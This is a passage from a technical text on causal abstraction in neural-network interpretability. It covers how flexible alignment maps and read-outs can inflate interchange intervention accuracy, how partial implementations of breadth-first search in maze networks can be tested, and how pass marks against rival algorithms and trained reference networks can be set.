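- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output as the clear winner.
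- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network solves the task on ordinary inputs, and so gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The proof builds a look-up table. Every input leaves a different pattern in a layer, so the function can make each new coordinate identify the whole input. After a swap, some coordinates identify the source and the spare ones identify the base. The function maps each combination to activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that these activations exist.

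An open 3×3 grid has 72 combinations of goal and agent position, so a table of 72 × 72 = 5,184 entries would cover every possible swap. The table would give a perfect IIA for breadth-first search whether or not the network computed a distance.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a function from examples, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could. For the equality task, they used small networks with 16 neurons per layer. Rotations gave high IIA in the first layer but much lower IIA in the third, which would normally suggest that the third layer no longer contains the variables. A non-linear function, implemented as an invertible neural network, gave near-perfect IIA in all three layers. On networks with random weights, the most flexible function still achieved an IIA of over 80%.

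They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each sentence mentioned two people, one of whom then gave something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The high-level model had one yes-or-no variable for the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but a non-linear alignment map reached an IIA of about 100% on untrained models of every size. These models do not meet the fifth condition, so the theorem does not cover this result.

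In practice, IIA for the hypothesis that the small network stores the first object stayed near 50%, even with non-linear functions. The function fitted over 99% of the training examples when Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000, but no more than 55% when they used 1.28 million. The function whose existence the theorem guarantees was probably too complicated for their invertible network to represent.

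Non-linear maps also made it impossible to tell rival algorithms apart. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each true or false, "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)" always has the same answer as "$b$ and ($a$ or $c$)", but the intermediate steps differ. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula's steps and another to use the second's. With linear maps, the correct algorithm had an IIA of about 1.0 on each network, while the wrong one had about 0.75 on the first network and 0.65 on the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored about 1.0 on both networks.

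Even the linear scores show how well a wrong algorithm can do. The swaps should have changed the answer half the time, so swaps that did nothing would have scored about 0.5.

### Why arrays make this worse

If each cell of a search array has its own map or read-out, the researcher gets a new chance to fit the data in every cell. A linear read-out is enough. Suppose a network only marks the goal's cell with a 1 and the other eight cells of the open 3×3 grid with 0. The read-out for the bottom left cell can weight each marker by its distance from that cell, with 2 for the top left and 4 for the top right, and so return the correct distance for every goal. Nine such read-outs, with 81 weights in total, reproduce every distance map on this grid.

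If the researcher copies the goal marker from the source run, this read-out returns the complete source map and scores 1 on exact match. Restricting the read-out to linear functions does not solve the problem, because the distances are all in its weights. The no-swap control would not detect the problem. The untrained-network control might, because a network with random weights can still pass on the goal's location.

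Larger grids give the read-out even more freedom. Suppose a layer has 32 activations for each cell of an 8×8 grid, or 2,048 activations. If each cell has its own linear read-out from the whole layer, with 2,048 weights and a constant, the 64 read-outs have 131,136 parameters. But an open grid of this size has only 64 distance maps, one per goal. With so many activations, the read-outs can probably fit all the maps exactly.

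### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to use one read-out for all cells and give it only the activations at the cell it is decoding. In the 8×8 example, this reduces the 131,136 numbers to 33. The read-out can no longer store a table of goals, because it applies the same weights everywhere. It can produce 4 in one corner and 1 beside the goal only if the network's activations at those two cells contain different information.

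The rival hypothesis that ignores walls can still pass the test when all cells share one read-out. If each cell's activations hold the number of rows and the number of columns to the goal, the same read-out can add them at every cell to get the distance ignoring walls. Sharing a read-out can also make a correct network fail if it uses a different code near the edges of the grid.

Some networks have no separate activations for each cell. Fang and Rajan's transformer had activations only for the query cell, but they could enter every cell the agent had visited as a query in turn and apply the same decoder. This is possible only if the network accepts such queries.

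A second remedy is to limit the complexity of the alignment map. The researcher can start with a rotation, add flexibility in steps, and fit each version to both the trained and the untrained network. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a non-linear map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model. Only the simpler maps therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one.

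Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They also find linear maps with a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can itself sometimes learn part of the task.

The third remedy is to test on cases that the map could not have memorized. In the main Pythia experiment, no test sentence had appeared in training, but the names had. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could not align the untrained model even with a complex map. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

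For mazes, a random split of base and source pairs has the same weakness as the original split of sentences, since the same goals and walls appear on both sides. The researcher should hold out whole wall layouts, some goal positions and, if possible, larger grids. A shared read-out can be applied unchanged to a larger grid, while separate read-outs have no weights for the new cells. If the network fails on larger grids, though, a low score there doesn't count against the alignment map. Held-out mazes also don't eliminate rival hypotheses that generalize, such as a rule that ignores walls, which is equally accurate on grids of any size.

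### The case against requiring linear maps

Requiring a linear map assumes that networks store information linearly. If a network stores a variable in some other way, a linear test can miss it and lead the researcher to reject a correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues therefore argue that causal abstraction cannot show how a network works without an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers cannot use a test that depends on this assumption to justify it.

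Even a simple change of scale can cause this failure. Suppose a network stores the value 1 at cells one step from the goal and halves the value with each further step. Each value then corresponds to exactly one distance. But if distances from 1 to 8 are equally common, the best linear read-out of distance (by squared error) predicts $6.0 - 6.02v$ from a value $v$. After rounding, it gives 0 for distance 1, 3 for distance 2, 4 for distance 3, 5 for distance 4, and 6 for all the others. It is right only for distance 6, one of the eight, although a linear read-out trained to predict the values would be perfect.

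*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them needlessly restrictive. It also describes small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, but when it was published, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable that way.

Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of map case by case. They lean towards linear maps for the Pythia task because the linear score followed the model's accuracy during training more closely than the non-linear score, but they could not formalise this intuition. For a search array, a researcher can at least make the assumption explicit by testing distances and values as separate hypotheses. Each hypothesis needs its own linear read-out, shared by all cells, and its own score on an untrained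 network.

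## Setting a pass mark for partial implementations

Some networks will score well above every control but well below the ceiling. Such a network may run part of the claimed algorithm, or a different algorithm that often gives the same answers. The researcher needs a way to tell these cases apart and a minimum score for accepting the claim.

### Four ways to run part of an algorithm

A network can run an algorithm for only some cells, for only some inputs, or for only part of what each cell should contain. It can also run the whole algorithm with random errors. The table shows what four hypothetical networks would score on an open 8×8 grid when the swap moves the goal from one corner to an adjacent one, which changes all 64 distances to the goal.

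| What the network gets right | Exact match | Changed cells | Wrong cells | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances up to 7 steps from the goal | 0 | 0.56 | all those further away | right up to 8 steps from the goal, then a guess |
| The full map, on 80% of pairs | 0.80 | 0.80 | whole maps at a time | right on the same 80% |
| The order of the distances, with every value doubled | 0 | 0.02 | all except the goal | always right |
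| Every cell, with an independent 3% chance of error | 0.14 | 0.97 | scattered | occasionally wrong |

Exact match and agreement on changed cells, combined with an error map and the moves, are usually enough to identify the kind of failure, but neither score is enough on its own.

It is easy to mistake systematic errors for random ones. If the last network's exact-match score were 0.60 instead of 0.14, its errors would be concentrated in some of the maps, which would suggest that the network runs the algorithm only for some inputs.

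A network that fits the algorithm only by coincidence can also make errors in a neat pattern. For example, a network that ignores walls is wrong only in cells where a wall lengthens the shortest route, so someone could describe it as running breadth-first search "except behind walls". The researcher can test that description by checking the values in the wrong cells. These should be old values or a "not reached" marker if a search stopped early, but they will be open-grid distances if the network ignores walls. An algorithm that also predicts the values in the wrong cells is a better explanation than a partial version of breadth-first search.

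### Restating the claim

"The network partly runs breadth-first search" predicts very little, because almost any result would fit it. The researcher should turn it into a high-level model that says what the network will do in every case. If the distances seem right only up to $k$ steps from the goal, the new model computes

$$A^{(k)}(c) = \min\big(d(c),\; k+1\big)$$

where $d(c)$ is the distance of cell $c$ from the goal and the value $k+1$ means "further than $k$". The researcher applies the same cap to the decoded map and scores exact match. A network that computes the first seven levels correctly and marks everything else as far away then goes from a score of 0 to a score of 1. If its far cells hold leftovers from the base map instead, some of them will probably be too small, and it will still fail.

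The capped model also makes the new prediction that an agent more than $k+1$ steps from the goal can't use the map to choose a direction, because every neighbouring cell has the same value. If the network still takes the shortest route from 15 steps away when $k$ is 7, it must be using something besides the capped map.

The other kinds of partial claim need different models. If the claim covers only some inputs, the model needs a condition that the researcher can check from the maze alone, such as "when the maze has no loops". If the claim is about coarser content, the model's array can record only which of each two neighbouring cells is closer to the goal, and exact match then requires every such comparison to be right. If the claim allows for random errors, the model needs an error rate, and exact match should be near the value that this rate implies, not near 1.

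### Can restating explain away any failure?

One of the imperfect responses to the 3×3 swap had a 3 in the bottom left corner, where the source map has a 4. With a cap at $k=2$, both numbers mean "further than 2", so the response matches perfectly:

```
source map      one wrong cell      source map capped at 2
2   1   0       2   1   0           2   1   0
3   2   1       3   2   1           3   2   1
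4   3   2       3   3   2           3   3   2
```

A researcher who wanted the network to pass could therefore present a random error as a discovery about how far it searches. With enough freedom to choose which cases the hypothesis covers, a researcher could make one fit any set of results. For example, "the network runs the algorithm on these 412 pairs and not on those 326" would fit the results perfectly without explaining them.

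The main defence is to test on new mazes. Suppose a network succeeds on a random 70% of pairs. A list of its past successes scores 100% on the old pairs, but no rule based on the mazes will do better than 70% on new ones. The cap at 2 also fails quickly if the 3 was a slip, because in larger mazes the network will write 4, 5 and 6 in cells where a search that stopped early could not have computed them. The researcher should also check the uncapped map, because a network with a full distance map passes every capped test. The cap is therefore informative only if the uncapped hypothesis fails.

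Testing each restated hypothesis on new mazes doesn't prevent one from eventually passing by luck. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. The report should therefore include the number of attempts.

A hypothesis can also pass because it specifies almost nothing. With $k=0$, the array records only which cell is the goal, so a network that never searched would pass, as would one that searched perfectly. Every restated hypothesis therefore needs a second number that measures how much it still covers.

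### Coverage against accuracy

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a hypothesis for which 70% of swaps succeed is mostly right or completely misleading about the network. They let different inputs have different high-level models, and report the share of inputs whose model describes any of the network's inner steps. They call this share the strength of the hypothesis.

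They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ from 1 to 10. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total remained by layer 11. In the layers between, no hypothesis about a single number or a partial sum was fully accurate, although $x+y$ did better than the other two partial sums. The network seemed to have reached different stages of the addition for different inputs.

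A combined model assigns each of the 1,000 inputs to one stage. For each candidate model, Pîslar and colleagues linked every pair of inputs with a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, according to how many of the two possible swaps between them worked. They then added inputs to a group, best-connected first, as long as the average weight stayed above a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest group to its model and repeated the procedure with the remaining inputs. Inputs that fitted no group went to a trivial model, which specifies only that the network computes the right answer, not how. The trivial model is always accurate, so a researcher can reach any accuracy by assigning more inputs to it.

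The trade-off was clear on another task, where the network evaluated short logical formulas with 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to work, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of the swaps had to work, every model, single or combined, covered all the inputs, so a pass mark of 0.8 would not have distinguished between them.

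Maze networks may need the same treatment. After a fixed number of iterations, a network might have completed seven levels of its search in some mazes and nine in others. A single cap would then fit poorly, while a combined model with a cap for each group of mazes could fit well. But Pîslar and colleagues built their groups from the results of the swaps, and their graphs included every possible input, so no inputs were left to test the grouping on. For mazes, the researcher would need a rule that assigns a new maze to its group before any swap.

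### Sorting inputs into buckets

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) adds this step. The method starts with inputs that the network answers correctly and draws a graph in which each input is a point. Two inputs are linked only if the swap gives the predicted result in both directions. The hypothesis holds perfectly on any group whose inputs are all linked to each other. Finding the largest such group is too slow in general, so the method grows groups from the ten best-connected inputs and accepts any group with at least 98% of the possible links. The largest accepted group becomes the "target bucket". After one or more rounds, the leftover inputs form another bucket, and a classifier learns to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

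In one test, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate "($a$ and $b$) or $c$", where each of the three statements was true half the time. The team deliberately started with a crude hypothesis that a single location holds the final answer. At one location midway through the computation, this hypothesis had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. That location actually held $c$, which matches the final answer whenever "$a$ and $b$" is false. This was almost always the case for inputs in the target bucket, while in the other bucket "$a$ and $b$" was true.

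A short calculation shows how $c$ alone can produce such a high score. After a swap, the network has the base input's "$a$ and $b$" and the source input's $c$, while the hypothesis predicts the source's answer. They disagree in two situations:

- The base's "$a$ and $b$" is false, the source's is true, and the source's $c$ is false. This has a probability of $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac{3}{32}$.
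- The base's "$a$ and $b$" is true and the source's answer is false. This has a probability of $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac38 = \tfrac{3}{32}$.

The expected IIA is therefore $26/32$, or 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. A swap with no effect would score 0.53. The location held one of the ingredients of the answer, so the score of 0.78 does not show that the network had mostly computed the answer by this point. Restating the hypothesis here made it more specific rather than weaker, and repeating the procedure on "$a$ and $b$" led the team to $a$ and $b$ themselves, and so to the full algorithm.

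The team reports high IIA within both buckets, but the bucket where "$a$ and $b$" is true shows a weakness of the method. The answer there is always "true", so no swap between two of its inputs should change it. Every pair is therefore uninformative, and even a useless location would score perfectly.

The same problem affects a test on Llama-3.1-8B that tried to isolate the language spoken in a city. IIA was only 14.3% overall, but bucketing produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. Swaps within a group replace "English" with "English" or "Spanish" with "Spanish", which should have no effect, so the high scores are weak evidence that the location holds the language at all. The researchers concluded that the location does not represent language in general. In a maze experiment scored on the next move, bucketing could similarly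 group all the mazes where the agent should go right. The researcher should leave uninformative pairs out of the graph or require each bucket to contain many informative ones.

A third test avoids this problem. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten sentences about people filling containers with liquids, then answered a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer through the position of the relevant sentence. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The target bucket mainly contained questions about the first three sentences and the last, and swaps between different positions in this group should change the answer. A classifier that used only the position picked out new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used features from the network's activations reached 98%. This is good evidence that the model runs the algorithm on some inputs, because the condition is simple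 and works on inputs outside the original graph.

Without such a check, a bucket can arise by luck alone. Suppose each swap succeeds independently 90% of the time, so that two inputs are linked with probability 0.81. A graph of 500 inputs should then contain groups of more than 30 in which every swap succeeded, even though nothing distinguishes their members from the other inputs. A classifier trained on such a group would do no better than chance on new inputs.

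### A benchmark with its own pass marks

Méloux and colleagues tried to find out which measures can separate good explanations from bad ones. They assembled ten systems with accepted high-level explanations, including a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, several electronic circuits, and the MOS 6502 processor. They also made faulty versions of the systems or their explanations, then compared more than thirty measures. Their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), is an average over interventions:

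$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\, D\big(\mathcal{H}_i,\; \tau(\mathcal{N}_i)\big) \,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_i$ is what the high-level model predicts after intervention $i$, $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the resulting state of the real system, $\tau$ translates that state into high-level terms, and $D$ measures how far the translated state is from the prediction. If $D$ is 0 for identical outputs and 1 otherwise, and the interventions are swaps, CAE equals 1 minus IIA. But CAE can also compare intermediate variables and change several variables at once. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to check that they don't matter.

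The team planted six faults that are hard or impossible to notice in ordinary runs. CAE detected all six and IIA detected two. In one fault that IIA missed, the explanation had the wrong intermediate value: the system doubled its input and added 3, while the explanation tripled the input, took two thirds of the result and added 3. Every swap gives the same output under both. The doubled distance map is the same kind of fault. A score based on the agent's moves misses it for the same reason, but decoding the array reveals it.

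IIA also failed to detect a backup path, through which two variables outside the explanation could change the output if they were disturbed independently. The equivalent check for a maze network is to swap activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis and see whether the map or the move changes. Not every activation outside the map is irrelevant, since the network also has to store the walls and the agent's position somewhere.

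For most of the systems, 30 interventions were enough to detect a bad explanation nearly every time. Rare faults required more. In the list-ranking test mentioned earlier, a 95% chance of detection required about $2.5\,\ell$ interventions for a list of $\ell$ items. In general, the number of interventions needed to detect a fault is proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the share of cases the fault affects.

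Méloux and colleagues used their results to set two marks for error measures scaled from 0 to 1. A measure should give at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for an invalid one.

### Why these marks do not carry over to search arrays

The marks reflect the gap between the good and bad explanations in that benchmark. None of the ten systems ran a search, and only one was a neural network, a small transformer that ranked three items. The wrong explanation for that network reversed the ranking, a much larger error than most plausible rivals to breadth-first search would produce.

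The rival that ignores walls would score well against these marks. On the earlier 8×8 grid with one thin wall, its share of wrong cells is at most 7/64 (0.109), which falls between the two marks. Unless the wall is directly beside the goal, the share is at most 6/64 (0.094), so the rival counts as valid. If the wall is placed at random, the average share is 0.008.

The meaning of 0.10 also depends on $D$. If $D$ is the share of wrong cells, an error of 0.10 on 8×8 maps is compatible with any exact-match score from 0 to 0.90.

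Even within the benchmark, there is not always a gap. The ideal gas law had an error of 0.02 in a thin gas, but the error climbed steadily as the density rose, until the law failed completely. The point on that curve where the law stops being valid is a matter of choice. Physicists therefore state the law together with its conditions, which is also the right approach for a search algorithm that works only up to a certain distance.

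### Networks known to run the algorithm

To learn what a correct hypothesis scores on search arrays, a researcher needs networks that are known to run the search. These can be constructed with Tracr, which compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer. For a grid, a researcher could also set the weights of a convolutional network by hand, with each layer performing one level of the search.

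*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero and that the network uses only a small part of its activations for the task. Ordinary networks are not like this, so an alignment map is probably harder to find in them, and a pass mark near 1 would be too high.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms, mostly ones written for Tracr. They started from the interchange training of Geiger and colleagues, which rewards a network for responding to swaps as the high-level model does. They found that this is not enough, because parts of the network that had no role in the algorithm could still affect the output even with an IIA of 100%. Their stricter version also swaps those parts during training and penalizes any change in the answer. They trained the 16 main networks until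 both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out data. The weights of these networks look much more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's weights do.

When the team replaced activations with zeros instead of swapping them, some of the supposedly irrelevant parts affected the output. This may mean the networks don't follow their algorithms perfectly, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. The networks are also very small, and each performs a single task. A researcher studying a maze solver would do better to train new networks with the same design and size as the one under test.

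Training a network to run an algorithm doesn't guarantee that it will. In 2022, Geiger and colleagues trained networks to follow written commands in a grid world. The high-level model found the target, computed its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent, and produced the moves. On commands with new combinations of colour or size, the best networks had an IIA of 70.7% and 75.3%. When the moves had to go in a new direction or have a new length, the IIA was 11.8% and 8.5%. The networks also failed most ordinary tasks of those last two kinds, so there was little correct behaviour for a swap to reproduce. Known networks can therefore serve as a standard only on mazes they can solve.

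### A procedure for setting the mark

The researcher can now set a mark for the particular hypothesis, score and mazes. The steps are:

1. Write the hypothesis as a high-level model, choose the score, and select new informative pairs.
2. Measure the controls and rival algorithms on those pairs. Call the best of their scores $r$.
3. Train several networks to run the hypothesized algorithm, and measure them on the same pairs with the same method for finding the alignment map and the read-out. Call the lowest of their scores $t$.
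4. Fix the mark between $r$ and $t$ before testing the network of interest.
5. Test that network, and accept the hypothesis only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above the mark.

If $r$ is close to $t$ or above it, no mark will work, and the researcher needs mazes on which the algorithms differ more.

Where to put the mark depends on how much of the algorithm the claim requires. A network that runs the algorithm on a share $q$ of the pairs and the best rival on the rest would score about

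$$\text{mark} = r + q\,(t - r)$$

With $q = 0.5$, the mark is halfway between the two, and a network that runs the algorithm on just over half the pairs can pass. A claim that the network "runs capped breadth-first search" should require a higher mark, perhaps $q = 0.8$.

Every restated hypothesis needs its own pass mark, because weaker hypotheses are easier for rivals to match. With one randomly placed wall on the 8×8 grid, the rival that ignores walls has an exact-match score of 0.875 on the full distance map. Capping the map at 3 raises that score to 0.946, because only 6 of the 112 possible walls change the capped map.

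### An example with invented numbers

All the results in this example are invented. A researcher tests whether a network computes a full distance map in 8×8 mazes with many inner walls. On 200 pairs, the exact-match score is 0.02 and agreement on changed cells is 0.71. The error map shows that nearly all the errors are more than nine steps from the goal. The researcher restates the hypothesis as breadth-first search capped at 9, then draws 738 new pairs with new wall layouts. Before running the network on them, the researcher measures the following:

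| Measured on the new pairs | Exact match, capped at 9 |
|---|---|
| No swap | 0.00 |
| Untrained network, with a new read-out | 0.06 |
| Search that ignores walls | 0.21 |
| Map of the most similar training maze | 0.34 |
| Five networks trained to run the capped search | 0.86, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.92 |

The best rival is a network that looks up the most similar maze it has seen, so $r = 0.34$ and $t = 0.86$. With $q = 0.8$, the mark is $0.34 + 0.8 \times 0.52 = 0.756$.

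The network then gets 612 of the 738 capped maps exactly right, or 0.83. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.88. The lower end is above 0.756, so the restated hypothesis passes. The uncapped hypothesis has already failed, so the cap is a real finding about this network.

If the network had got 575 maps right, its score of 0.78 would also have been above the mark, but the interval would have started at 0.73, so the researcher could not have accepted the hypothesis. Settling a difference that small would take about 3,500 pairs.

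### The trouble with a fixed mark

A fixed mark such as 0.9 is simpler, and nobody can lower it to suit a favourite network. But in the invented example, it would have rejected the network under test and three of the five networks trained to run the algorithm. With one random wall, it would also have accepted the rival that ignores walls, because that rival gets 99% of cells right on average.

Published results also show that a pass mark can accept a wrong alignment or reject a partial implementation. The wrong alignment map for the small network with two inputs had an IIA of 0.94. Geiger and colleagues describe another two-input network for the same task that answers every input correctly but has an IIA of only 0.8125, because 6 of its 32 possible swaps fail. A single training step corrected all six. It would be odd to say that the network implemented none of the algorithm before that step.

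The choice of inputs can matter more than any reasonable choice of pass mark. In the task with four handwritten digits, a network with ordinary training had an IIA of 88.8% on pairs like those in its training data, just below 90%. Its IIA fell to 20.6% on pairs with unfamiliar combinations of digits, and it solved none of the ordinary problems with such combinations.

Fixing the mark in advance also prevents a researcher from lowering it for a favourite network, but the mark can be too low if the list of rival algorithms is incomplete. If someone later finds another algorithm that scores 0.60 on the 738 pairs in the example, the mark rises to $0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.26 = 0.808$. The network then no longer passes, because its interval starts at 0.78.
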